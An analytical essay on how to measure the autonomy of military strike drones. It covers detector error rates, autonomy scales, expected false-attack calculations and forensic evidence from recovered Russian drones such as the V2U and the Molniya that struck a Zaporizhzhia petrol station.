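A drone permitted to attack only tanks may still hit something else, because detectors make mistakes, especially in poor conditions. Distance is the simplest cause. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 6-metre truck seen from the side is about 100 pixels long at 100 metres, 20 at 500 metres and 5 at 2 kilometres. A person half a metre wide is about 8 pixels wide at 100 metres. A zoom lens increases these numbers but narrows the view.

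Researchers commonly call an object small if its bounding box covers less than 32 × 32 pixels. In the VisDrone pictures, 68% of objects are that small. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) calls anything below 8 × 8 pixels extremely tiny. The truck at 2 kilometres and the person at 100 metres could both fall below that limit.

A small error also matters more when the box is small. Researchers measure how well a predicted box fits by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. *A2A-UAV* (2026), which tests detectors on pictures of flying drones, calculates that an error of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically reduces this score to 0.53 for an 18 × 18 pixel box. The same error would reduce it only to 0.89 for a 100 × 100 pixel box. Many tests count a detection as correct only if the score is at least 0.5, and an error of 4 pixels in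 both directions would put the smaller box below that.

In the same study, the detector gave the drones it found confidence scores of 0.91 to 1.00 in daytime pictures but 0.76 to 0.98 at night, when a drone appeared mainly as a spot of light. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude some of the night-time detections. A crew that lowered the threshold to keep them would also accept more false matches.

Fog can reduce detection accuracy much more. Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, tested detectors that look for drones from the ground. Their main score, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes fit, fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with much of the loss already present in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy pictures raised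 the score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it reduced performance in clear weather by 9.1%, and performance still collapsed in extreme fog. Results may differ for trucks seen from above against fields and trees, but the study is still a good reason to doubt any accuracy figure reported without the weather conditions.

Camouflage affects the levels of the tree differently. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses pictures of 15 classes of military vehicle, seven of which also appear under foliage, netting or special multispectral camouflage. Most of the pictures are close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles remain easy to see, but similar models become difficult to tell apart because the camouflage hides the details that distinguish them. A drone with a list of ten tank models would then have more trouble than a drone that may attack any vehicle.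 Vehicles may be harder to find from the air and at a distance than in these pictures.

There is less evidence from combat. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that footage of Russia's Lancet-3 suggests successful strikes on some artillery and rocket launchers but doesn't show the drone attacking camouflaged targets. This may be because of a limit in the software or because operators didn't find such targets.

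Decoys are built to match the target profile, so a detector that labels an inflatable tank as a tank is working as trained. An army that loses many drones to decoys might add a check for engine heat, which would narrow the profile even though the label would still be "tank".

However, a narrow profile misses more real targets in small or foggy images, which gives an army that wants more hits a reason to lower the threshold or to replace ten tank models with "armoured vehicle". Molfar argues that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter much to an attacker with enough cheap weapons. This may be true of the military result, since the attacker can send more drones, but 100 drones with that error rate would make about 25 mistakes and 1,000 would make about 250. If "vehicle" has replaced the tank models, many more of the things they hit by mistake could belong to civilians.

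## Why the measures do not add up to one score

Four values per drone are awkward to compare, so most discussions of autonomous weapons use a single scale. The best-known scale has three positions. *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) takes its version from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input.

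Other scales have more steps. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale, which Alwardt and Krüger also describe, has five levels. A human does everything at level 1 and chooses from the software's suggestions at level 2. The software selects a target and waits for approval at level 3, gives the human a limited time to veto at level 4, and attacks without human involvement at level 5.

The Fourth Law, the Kyiv company behind the TFL-1 homing module, has its own five levels, which are a plan for developing products. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists them as terminal guidance, bombing guidance, search and destroy, full navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, the founder calls last-mile targeting the first of five steps towards drones that run their own missions. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals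 Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* adds swarming to the later stages.

Only one of the five steps, level 3, lets the drone choose a target, because it adds the search. At level 2, the operator still designates the target, and the software works out when to release the bomb. Levels 4 and 5 add flying skills, which could lengthen the time a drone spends beyond human reach but don't widen the choice of targets.

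### Same level, different drones

Suppose two drones are both at The Fourth Law's level 3. One searches 1 square kilometre for two minutes and may attack a single model of tank. The other searches 100 square kilometres for two hours and may attack any vehicle. They have the same level even though the second drone has 100 times the authorised area, 60 times the search duration and a much broader target class.

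*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the ten quadcopters that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut in the same category as the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. That makes sense in an argument for new law, because software apparently chose the target in both cases. But the quadcopters reportedly had a whole area in which to choose targets, while the Russian drone had only one petrol station.

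A level can also stay the same while a product changes. TFL-1's maximum lock-on distance doubled in the year to July 2026, but according to DroneXL, the company still described the module as Level 1.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, rejected autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) because they wrongly imply that a vehicle operates at one level for an entire mission. In practice, several functions run at once, people and software share each one differently, and the division changes during the mission. An FPV drone might fly under full human control for 20 minutes, hold its course alone for two minutes during jamming, and then home in on a target by itself. The board was mainly worried about bad design, but its objection applies equally to measurement.

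*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes how Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, recorded which of about 20 capabilities, such as homing and target identification, each of 284 weapons had. She grouped these capabilities into three indices. Most "smart" weapons rated high on moving by themselves and on identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or make plans. A single score would have hidden that difference. But a yes-or-no entry for target identification can't show whether a weapon searches for a minute or a day.

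Roff also thinks that talk of a human "in the loop" obscures what is wrong with autonomous weapons. Nobody expects an aircraft to go to war on its own initiative, so there is always a human in some loop. The important question is how much that person has left for the machine to decide.

### Multiplying the measures

One alternative is to multiply the four measures. A drone would then score high if it flew unsupervised for a long time, searched a large area for a long time, and had a broad choice of targets.

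Multiplying the measures fails for drones that don't search. A drone flying to the stored coordinates of a building has an authorised search area of zero, so its product is zero whether it is beyond recall for 22 minutes or 10 hours. An FPV drone under full human control also scores zero.

For drones that do search, multiplying the measures counts search time more than once. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates the area searched from width, speed and time. If a drone without a link searches for 20 minutes instead of 10, its covered area, search duration and, leaving aside the flight out, unsupervised time all double. Their product is eight times as large, although the drone has only searched for twice as long. Using the authorised area instead avoids this automatic dependence on time, because people set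 it. But crews will usually allow more time for a larger area, so the two will still tend to rise together.

Adding 1 to each measure before multiplying would remove the zeros, but the ranking would then depend on the units. Suppose one drone searches 0.5 square kilometres for an hour and another searches 5 square kilometres for 10 minutes, and they are otherwise identical. The first drone scores higher on area and duration combined if time is measured in minutes (1.5 × 61 = 91.5, against 6 × 11 = 66), but the second scores higher if time is measured in hours (7, against 3).

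The levels in the tree of target classes are also hard to combine with the other measures, because "vehicle" is broader than "truck", but not by any number it would make sense to multiply by.

### Three invented drones

A weighted sum avoids the zeros, but someone has to choose the weights. The drones in this table have no link during the times shown, which exclude the flight to the search area.

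| | Tank drone | Radar drone | Vehicle drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | 20 seconds | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Authorised area | 0 | 100 km² | 4 km² |
| Search duration | 0 | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| What it may attack | The one tank a pilot marked | Radars (level 2) | Any vehicle (level 1) |

The tank drone is lowest on every measure. The radar drone is highest on three, but the vehicle drone may attack a much wider range of objects.

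To calculate a score, an analyst could give the highest value on each measure 1 point and scale the other values in proportion. For the range of targets, the analyst might assign 0 to the marked tank, 0.5 to radars and 1 to any vehicle. With equal weights, the radar drone scores 0.88 and the vehicle drone 0.28. If the range of targets gets 70% of the weight and the other measures get 10% each, the vehicle drone scores 0.71 and the radar drone 0.65. The vehicle drone overtakes the radar drone when the range of targets gets about 66% of the weight. The tank drone scores almost zero with either set of weights.

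Someone who worries about drivers on an ordinary road might reasonably give most weight to the range of targets, while someone who worries about losing control of a weapon might reasonably give more weight to time. Weighting the measures equally isn't neutral, because a longer search raises two or three of them at once.

### When one drone is higher than another

Some comparisons hold whatever the weights. One drone dominates another if it is higher on at least one measure and lower on none. The radar drone and the vehicle drone both dominate the tank drone, so any score that rises with each measure will rank the tank drone last. Neither the radar drone nor the vehicle drone dominates the other.

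Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of drones and leaves others unranked. Adding measures usually leaves fewer pairs ranked. If four measures were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen drones dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With seven measures, it would be one in 64. The chance should be higher for real drones because loiter time and search area tend to rise together.

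Alwardt and Krüger's paper rates weapons on three separate axes: how complex the surroundings are, how little control humans keep, and how much situational awareness the system has. Its illustrative ratings allow some pairs of weapons to be ranked but not others. The Reaper, a large American drone with a remote crew, has the same rating for surroundings as a cruise missile and higher ratings on the other two axes, so it dominates the missile, though the paper doesn't use that term. An anti-personnel mine and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, can't be ranked because the mine leaves humans less control but the Phalanx has far more situational awareness.

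The comparison also depends on which measures are chosen. Alwardt and Krüger rate the cruise missile as under total human control because people fix its actions in advance. A missile that nobody can recall would score higher on unsupervised time than a Reaper whose crew stays in contact, so the Reaper would no longer equal or exceed it on every measure.

Dominance is most useful for comparing versions of the same drone. The 1,000-metre version of TFL-1 dominates the 500-metre version because its maximum unsupervised time is longer and neither version has a search area, search duration or target classes. The increase is clear even though the level hasn't changed. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) lists larger areas, longer operation and more complex target profiles as separate developments. An upgrade that doubled the search area but removed half the target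 classes would be neither an increase nor a decrease overall.

### An index with fifteen ingredients

A single score would still be useful for a treaty that restricts some weapons and permits others, because it is easier to draw a line on one scale. *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann, Alwardt and colleagues, 2015) proposes such a scale. It rates a weapon on fifteen characteristics in five groups, covering physical properties, armament, relation to humans, information processing and exposure. A formula turns the ratings into a percentage of the maximum score.

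They tried this on eleven cases and tentatively suggested looking more closely at anything that scored 50% or more. Only three cases scored that high: an autonomous combat aircraft that they extrapolated from an American programme, an imaginary robot insect, and a swarm of those insects. Harpy, the Israeli drone that can hunt radars for hours without supervision, was also among the eleven but scored below 50%.

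Dickow and colleagues see the result as support for the 50% line because it matches the common view that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. If the index is meant to settle which weapons count as too autonomous, checking it against existing opinion on that question is rather circular. The check is especially weak because an armed force could already buy Harpy. The score also deliberately combines autonomy with military power, because they want to measure risk to international security. A larger warhead could therefore raise a drone's score without giving its software any new choice.

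Many of the inputs are acknowledged estimates because the real values are secret. The four measures have the same problem, but a table that lists them separately shows a gap where a value is missing. In a total, readers can't see which part was a guess.

### The expected number of wrong attacks

The strongest candidate for a combined figure is the expected number of wrong attacks in a search, which comes from American research on search munitions such as LOCAAS. Its meaning is plain, and it does not require invented weights.

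Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with false targets, which are objects that could fool the recognition software, for example because they have a similar size and shape to the target. The false-attack rate is

α = η × p

where η is the number of false targets per square kilometre and p is the chance that the munition attacks one when it comes across it. With two false targets per square kilometre and a p of 0.5%, α is 0.01 per square kilometre.

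If Q is the covered area, the expected number of wrong attacks is αQ. For 50 square kilometres, that is 0.5. This would be the average number of false alarms if the munition only reported what it found and kept searching. A strike drone destroys itself in its first attack, so a more useful figure is the chance of at least one:

P = 1 − exp(−αQ)

This treats the false targets as scattered at random. With an α of 0.01 and 50 square kilometres, the chance is 39%.

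That assumes the drone doesn't find a real target first. Suppose, using values from Jacques's examples, that the area also contains one real target for every 10 square kilometres and the software recognises 80% of them. The drone then meets and recognises 0.08 real targets per square kilometre, eight times the false-attack rate, so most flights end in a correct attack and the chance of a wrong one falls to 11%. The same drone searching the same area is more than three times as likely to attack the wrong thing if the enemy has already left.

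Commanders want to know something close to this combined figure. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. He gives the search area as 62 square miles (161 square kilometres). If LOCAAS covered all of it without finding a real target, an α of 0.01 would mean an 80% chance of a wrong attack.

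The figure could also serve as a limit. Kish and colleagues let the designer or mission planner set a maximum for the probability of a false attack. If that maximum were 5% and α were 0.01, a drone that found no real target could cover only about 5 square kilometres.

### Risk is not authority

Even if everyone knew α, the result would measure risk rather than machine authority. Moving a drone from a busy junction to an empty desert or improving its recognition software lowers the risk, but the drone still makes the same choices without a human confirming them.

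Humans also attack the wrong targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. Human operators made most of those errors. A drone flown by an operator can therefore have zero machine authority and still carry a considerable risk of attacking the wrong target.

Which drone is riskier also depends on what counts as a wrong attack. Suppose the vehicle drone searches its whole 4 square kilometres, finds no military vehicle, and would attack 90% of the civilian vehicles it passes. If there are five of those per square kilometre and attacking them counts as wrong, α is 4.5 and a wrong attack is practically certain. Yet attacking a delivery van is not a recognition error, because a van is a vehicle. If only recognition errors count, such as attacks on sheds, α might be 0.01 and the chance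 of a wrong attack 4%. For the radar drone, an α of 0.0005 over 100 square kilometres gives 5%. The vehicle drone is therefore far riskier than the radar drone if attacks on civilian vehicles count as wrong, and slightly safer if only recognition errors do.

The values of α are the biggest practical obstacle. Jacques's are assumptions that run from 0.001 to 0.1, and over 50 square kilometres they give very different answers:

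| False attacks per km² (α) | Expected number (αQ) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 99% |

A drone's α varies with the target and the terrain. Jacques notes that it would be much lower in a search for Scud missile launchers in a desert than in a search for a command van near a highway intersection. Flight tests with the sensor can provide p, but someone has to estimate η for each kind of terrain. Readers also have to check how each paper defines α, because Kish and colleagues use it for the density of false targets alone.

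Armed forces and manufacturers almost never publish such rates, and they may not know the rates for drones without a link. These drones can leave no operator logs or video (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so a crew may be unable to tell afterwards whether an attack was correct.

Drones with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Jacques's examples, a munition attacks 10% of the false targets it meets, but it misidentifies some kinds of object more often than others. If one munition has misidentified an object, the chance that the next one does too rises to 14.5%. Evaluators therefore can't apply the error rate from a single test flight to ten drones as if each made its errors independently.

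### What all four measures leave out

None of the measures counts nearby civilians, although long unsupervised operation matters much less where there are none. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine fielded in 1979, could wait on the sea floor, detect a hostile submarine and release a torpedo at it without further human involvement. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low because there was nothing civilian under the water, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. By contrast, DroneXL reports that Ukraine keeps humans in charge of choosing targets for its long-range drone strikes because the drones spend hours over civilian areas.

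The measures also leave out how many drones one operator supervises. If an operator watches 20 drones with working links, each drone has an unsupervised time near zero. But if each drone proposes one target a minute and the operator needs five seconds to judge each one, the operator needs 100 seconds to check a minute's proposals. Some attacks will go ahead unexamined, or the drones will have to wait.

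A short unsupervised time doesn't show that the operator had a realistic chance to call off the attack. At Sharkey's level 4, a veto window of two seconds counts the same as one of two minutes. The operator also needs a picture clear enough to reveal a mistake. An entry for a drone with an abort function should therefore include the time between when the software selects a target and the last moment the operator can veto the attack, what the operator could see, and how many other drones the operator was watching.

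Work argues against requiring that a human be able to stop every weapon at every step. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each one picks its own vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work fears that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons that cause more harm to civilians. His objection is fair for an attack that lasts seconds over about 0.07 square kilometres, but much weaker for a drone that circles for four hours, since one person would have plenty of time to check a proposed target. Work himself writes that a data link could have solved the problem for LOCAAS, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

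## What wreckage and onboard software reveal

Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes the limits its crews set for their drones. A drone that crashes without exploding may still have some of those limits stored in its memory, and investigators can narrow down others by examining its radio, battery and computer. Ukrainian investigators take such wrecks apart, and Ukraine's military intelligence service lists many of the parts on its public War & Sanctions portal.

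### What each part can establish

| Part | Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna or modem | Unsupervised time | Nobody could call off the attack by radio | Whether the drone chose its target or flew to stored coordinates |
| Stored terrain images | Authorised area | Roughly where the drone could navigate | Where along the route it could pick a target |
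| Recognition software | Target classes | Which kinds of object the drone could label | Which of them it was allowed to attack |
| Battery or fuel tank | Search duration | The longest possible flight | How much of the flight was a search |
| Computer without readable software | None directly | That recognition was possible | Whether the drone recognised anything |

A drone that cannot receive a signal cannot be recalled after launch, so its unsupervised time equals its flight time. Before investigators conclude this from a missing antenna, they have to rule out that the antenna burned or broke off in the crash. They also have to look for a cable. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, Russia is testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone. That version would need no control antenna, but its pilot could still turn it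 away until the last moment.

A drone without any communication link may still not have chosen its own target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that drones can fly to preprogrammed coordinates with decades-old autopilot technology. Such a drone could still use a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and computer vision, to navigate by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the ground. The article therefore goes a little too far in saying that the drone would have no use for one. Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated this way in the 1980s, Molfar notes, and a computer the size of a credit card is enough for it today. A Jetson Orin has more power than navigation needs, which makes it more likely that the drone also recognises objects but doesn't prove it.

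Stored terrain images can give an outer limit for the authorised area if the drone cannot navigate outside the terrain they cover. This limit may be much larger than the authorised area itself. A strip of images 14 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide covers 14 square kilometres. If the software may pick a target only within 200 metres of the end point, the authorised area is about 0.13 square kilometres, less than a hundredth of the strip.

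A battery-powered drone's flight time is roughly the battery's capacity divided by the average current the drone draws. A 34 amp-hour battery lasts an hour at 34 amps but only 51 minutes at 40 amps, an increase in current that a headwind might cause over calm air.

Recognition software is the most valuable find because it is the only part that gives direct evidence of target classes. Its labels show what the drone can recognise, but the drone may be set to attack only some of those things. If investigators recover a working copy, they could test it on pictures of objects that resemble the target, such as water tanks and tanker lorries for a drone designed to attack propane tanks. The results would help to estimate how often the drone attacks the false targets it encounters.

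### What a computer alone shows

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, counts 705 AI-relevant components in Russian uncrewed aircraft that Ukraine has recovered. CSIS started with the War & Sanctions database, which listed more than 5,350 electronic components in January 2026. From the parts found in uncrewed aircraft, CSIS selected those that onboard AI could use: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

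The 705 parts CSIS counted include every processor that could in theory support AI, along with sensors such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, which also keep ordinary drones level. A single design can contribute many parts, so the count doesn't mean that Ukraine has recovered 705 autonomous drones. By March 2026 the database listed 5,534 components from 190 weapon units (DroneXL, 2026), or about 29 per unit. CSIS mainly wanted to trace suppliers, and found that American companies made a little under 57% of the processors. It acknowledges that the parts alone don't confirm that a drone operated autonomously.

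One of the computers in the count, an older Nvidia Jetson, came from a ZALA 421-16E. This is a reconnaissance drone, so it has no target classes, regardless of what its software recognises.

People can disagree widely about what the same computer does in a strike drone. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) records a Jetson Orin computer in a version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range strike drone. The entry names the part, its maker and the maker's home country, but not what the computer did in flight. Analysts cited by UNITED24 Media think it steers the drone in the last stretch, much like a missile's seeker head. But a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, calls the drone an autonomous platform that decides and strikes without external commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson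 Orin*. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) leaves both possibilities open.

If the computer only homes in on an object that a person has chosen, the Shahed's authorised area is zero and it has no target classes. If Klochkov is right, both values could be large. The computer doesn't show which is true, so an analyst should leave both entries blank, because a zero would be as much of a guess as a high number.

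Ukraine's military intelligence was more careful about the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile. It concluded that the missile's Jetson Orin module "may indicate" the use of AI, according to *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026). The Insider reports that markings on the module show it was made in March 2025, so the missile it came from cannot have been assembled earlier. Such dates can help put different versions of a weapon in order.

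### The V2U with and without a modem

The V2U is a small Russian strike drone with a wingspan of 1.2 metres. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis of its parts in June 2025 and described its key feature as the ability to search for and select targets autonomously. Mezha's *GUR revealed details of a new Russian AI drone* lists a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer with a Jetson Orin module, a single satellite-navigation module, and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A Russian operator could use the modem to fly the V2U over the mobile network like an FPV drone.

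The intelligence service inferred from the single navigation module that Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of jamming, and thought the drone compares its camera picture with stored photographs. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* treats satellite navigation as one of several methods the drone can still use. Which account is right affects how accurately the drone stays inside its authorised area, but not the size of that area.

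The summary of the CSIS report and the intelligence service seem to contradict each other, most likely because they describe different versions of the V2U. The summary cites Ukrainian analysis showing that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts needed for operator control. Later in the report, CSIS explains that the V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for LTE, a mobile data standard, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link.

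The dates in the New York Times account fit this explanation. According to DroneXL, the Times reports that Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, after several months of testing self-targeting on the V2U. Some of those V2U flights used only terminal homing on a target a human had picked, so even a later V2U may have more than one operating mode. CSIS also names a different circuit board, the Leetop A603. This could be another design change or a mistake, and it doesn't affect any of the measures.

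The table lists the versions and modes separately. Its flight time of up to an hour comes from Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which also reports a 34 amp-hour battery and a cruising speed of 60 km/h.

| | Mid-2025, operator flying | Mid-2025, searching by itself | Late 2025, searching by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | Close to zero while the link holds | From close to zero to 1 hour | Whole flight, up to 1 hour |
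| Authorised area | Zero | Unknown | Unknown |
| Search duration | Zero | Less than 1 hour | Less than 1 hour |
| Target classes | None | Unknown | Unknown |

If the findings were conflicting readings of one design, an analyst could not separate the last two columns and would have to record the unsupervised time as a disputed range, from close to zero to an hour.

Without the modem, operators could no longer fly the drone by hand over the mobile network, and every flight was unsupervised from launch. Removing it didn't necessarily mean that the drone searched a larger area or attacked more kinds of object. The presence of a modem also doesn't prove that anyone was supervising. Mobile coverage can be patchy near the front, and if a V2U lost it 10 kilometres from its target, operators would be unable to recall it for the last 10 minutes of its flight.

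If the search area is 30 kilometres away, the flight out takes 30 minutes at cruising speed and leaves at most 30 for the search. CSIS's estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres fits these figures. Calibre Defence gives 80 kilometres for the electric version, which would take 80 minutes at 60 km/h, so that drone would have to fly faster or stay airborne longer. A petrol version can fly more than 100 kilometres, which would take more than 100 minutes at the same speed. A reconnaissance version carries extra batteries in place of the warhead, so investigators who find a large battery need to check which version they have before recording its endurance as the strike drone's.

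The V2U's target classes are even less certain. In June 2025 Calibre Defence said it was unclear what the drones had learned to attack. It thought armoured vehicles would be fairly easy to recognise, but soldiers in civilian cars would be very hard to identify unless the drone saw them get in. CSIS says that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used detector, and recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These two claims are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally labels every object it detects. Knowing that the drone runs YOLOv5 also wouldn't identify its target classes, because developers can train the detector on any set of labels.

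CSIS's main combat example doesn't settle the question either. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Calibre Defence appears to describe the same attack, on the village of Velykyi Burluk, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister. He reported that the drones circled above the village before diving towards cars and people at a market. CSIS treats the case as autonomous target selection, but an operator may have chosen the market, since the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months had modems. If the software chose it, the attack list included cars, people or both, but nothing about the list can be inferred from a target an operator chose.

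One of the seven drones had colourful markings on its wings, which Beskrestnov believes help the drones to recognise each other. CSIS agrees but calls this an inference. The markings could also just help a crew tell its drones apart. If the drones do recognise each other, they may have influenced each other's choices, and an analyst should record the group's search area as well as each drone's.

### The Molniya that flew towards a petrol station

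An ordinary Molniya carries a camera and some machine vision. According to CSIS, the operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The software doesn't classify the object, so an ordinary Molniya has no authorised area or target classes. CSIS adds that all mass-produced versions have these basic AI functions. Finding a camera and a computer in a Molniya wreck therefore doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target.

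Investigators had more evidence after the strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times account from August, this drone and other Molniyas that hit the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer from the 6 July drone was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts who examined it, showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

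The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The radio silence is useful evidence because it was observed during the flight. A silent drone could still carry a receiver, and a wreck could have lost its antenna in the crash, but both are unlikely to be true of the same drones. According to ZN.UA, the computers and missing antennas first made the Ukrainian military suspect autonomy, and further investigation supported the idea.

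Because the operators had chosen a single petrol station, the published facts allow rough estimates of all four measures.

| Measure | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | 7 to 30 minutes | No link; 14 to 40 km at an assumed 80 to 120 km/h |
| Authorised area | 0.008 to 0.79 km² | Assumed radius of 50 to 500 m around the station |
| Search duration | 2 to 23 seconds | Straight flight from the edge of that circle to its centre |
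| Target classes | One or two at level 2, with ordinary civilian uses | Investigators' description of the software |

Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, and the standard Molniya has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The drone may not have flown in a straight line, but even a long detour would have added only minutes to its flight.

Propane tanks are the best-supported target class. Militarnyi writes more broadly of "petrol station infrastructure", which could include the pumps. According to DroneXL, local air-defence officials said that Russia's autonomous tests in the city had concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. A recruitment office looks much like any other office from the air, so a drone sent against one was probably searching for a particular building, which would not add a target class.

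Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is one of several headlines that put the drone in the highest category of autonomy. The label fits its unsupervised time, because nobody could stop it after launch. But LOCAAS was meant to search 113 square kilometres, more than 140 times the largest estimate of this drone's authorised area, and the drone's search probably lasted seconds, compared with hours for Harpy. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute comes closer to what the measures show when he describes the Molniya as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt specific objects.

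The small area estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the operators chose one station. Militarnyi says more loosely that they designated "an area or target". If they had let the drone attack propane tanks anywhere in a district of 5 square kilometres, the authorised area would be at least six times the largest estimate in the table, and the search could have lasted minutes. The software might contain the actual boundary. If the investigators have found it, publishing it would improve the entry more than further detail about the computer would.

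The drone may not have chosen a target on this flight. It crashed while trying to get around an apartment building, perhaps before its camera could see any propane tanks. A log of what the software detected could settle this, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one. The table therefore describes what the drone was probably allowed to do. If it crashed before reaching the area around the station, it spent no time searching.

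Poor navigation seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths, so neither better recognition of propane tanks nor a smaller authorised area would have prevented them.

The type of target also reveals little about whether a person or software chose it. Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, the city's acting mayor told CNN, according to DroneXL. Pilots can also fly drones into petrol stations, so we can't assume that all 54 attacks were autonomous.

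### Who has seen the evidence

Almost everything known about the Zaporizhzhia drone's software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed New York Times reporters the wrecks of two AI-equipped Molniyas, and the reporters photographed a computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin. This is good evidence that some Molniyas carry the computer, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. Neither the photographs nor Nvidia's confirmation shows what the software does.

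Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to dangerous Russian weapons and the Western parts inside them, though this doesn't make its findings wrong. The details are specific enough for an outside laboratory to check with a copy of the software. The many articles about the strike add little confirmation because they mostly repeat the New York Times. CSIS has done its own research, but for the V2U it too relies largely on Ukrainian technical analysis.

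Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that Russian authorities haven't publicly acknowledged the incident. In September 2026 the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov told Lenta.ru that AI helps Molniya drones operate effectively. His remark supports the general claim that these drones use AI, but it is equally consistent with the ordinary version with terminal homing.

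### Which drones survive to be examined

A successful strike destroys most of the evidence, so investigators learn more from drones that fail. Some of the AI-equipped Molniyas that reached Zaporizhzhia didn't explode and stayed largely intact. Others may be harder to examine. According to Euromaidan Press, Beskrestnov said one intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit designed to blow up the drone when someone opens the top cover.

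This can make readable wrecks unrepresentative. Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, of which 20 are test versions without such a circuit and 80 are finished versions with one. If investigators can read the software of half the test versions but only 5% of the finished ones, they end up with 10 test versions and 4 finished ones. Test versions then make up 71% of the readable wrecks but only 20% of the launches. If the two versions had different target classes, the readable wrecks would overstate how common the test versions' classes were among the drones launched.

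In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported 30 to 50 V2U flights a day, which would be 900 to 1,500 a month. At that rate, a few wrecks can prove that a version without a modem exists, but they can't show how common it is. Reports also differ on how widely Russia uses the autonomous version of the Molniya. Three days before the petrol station strike, Zakharchenko (2026) wrote in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun to deploy it on a mass scale, while the New York Times described an experimental system that Russia had been testing since May. Both could be true if Russia tests its drones in large numbers, as CSIS's account of Russian wartime development suggests it might.

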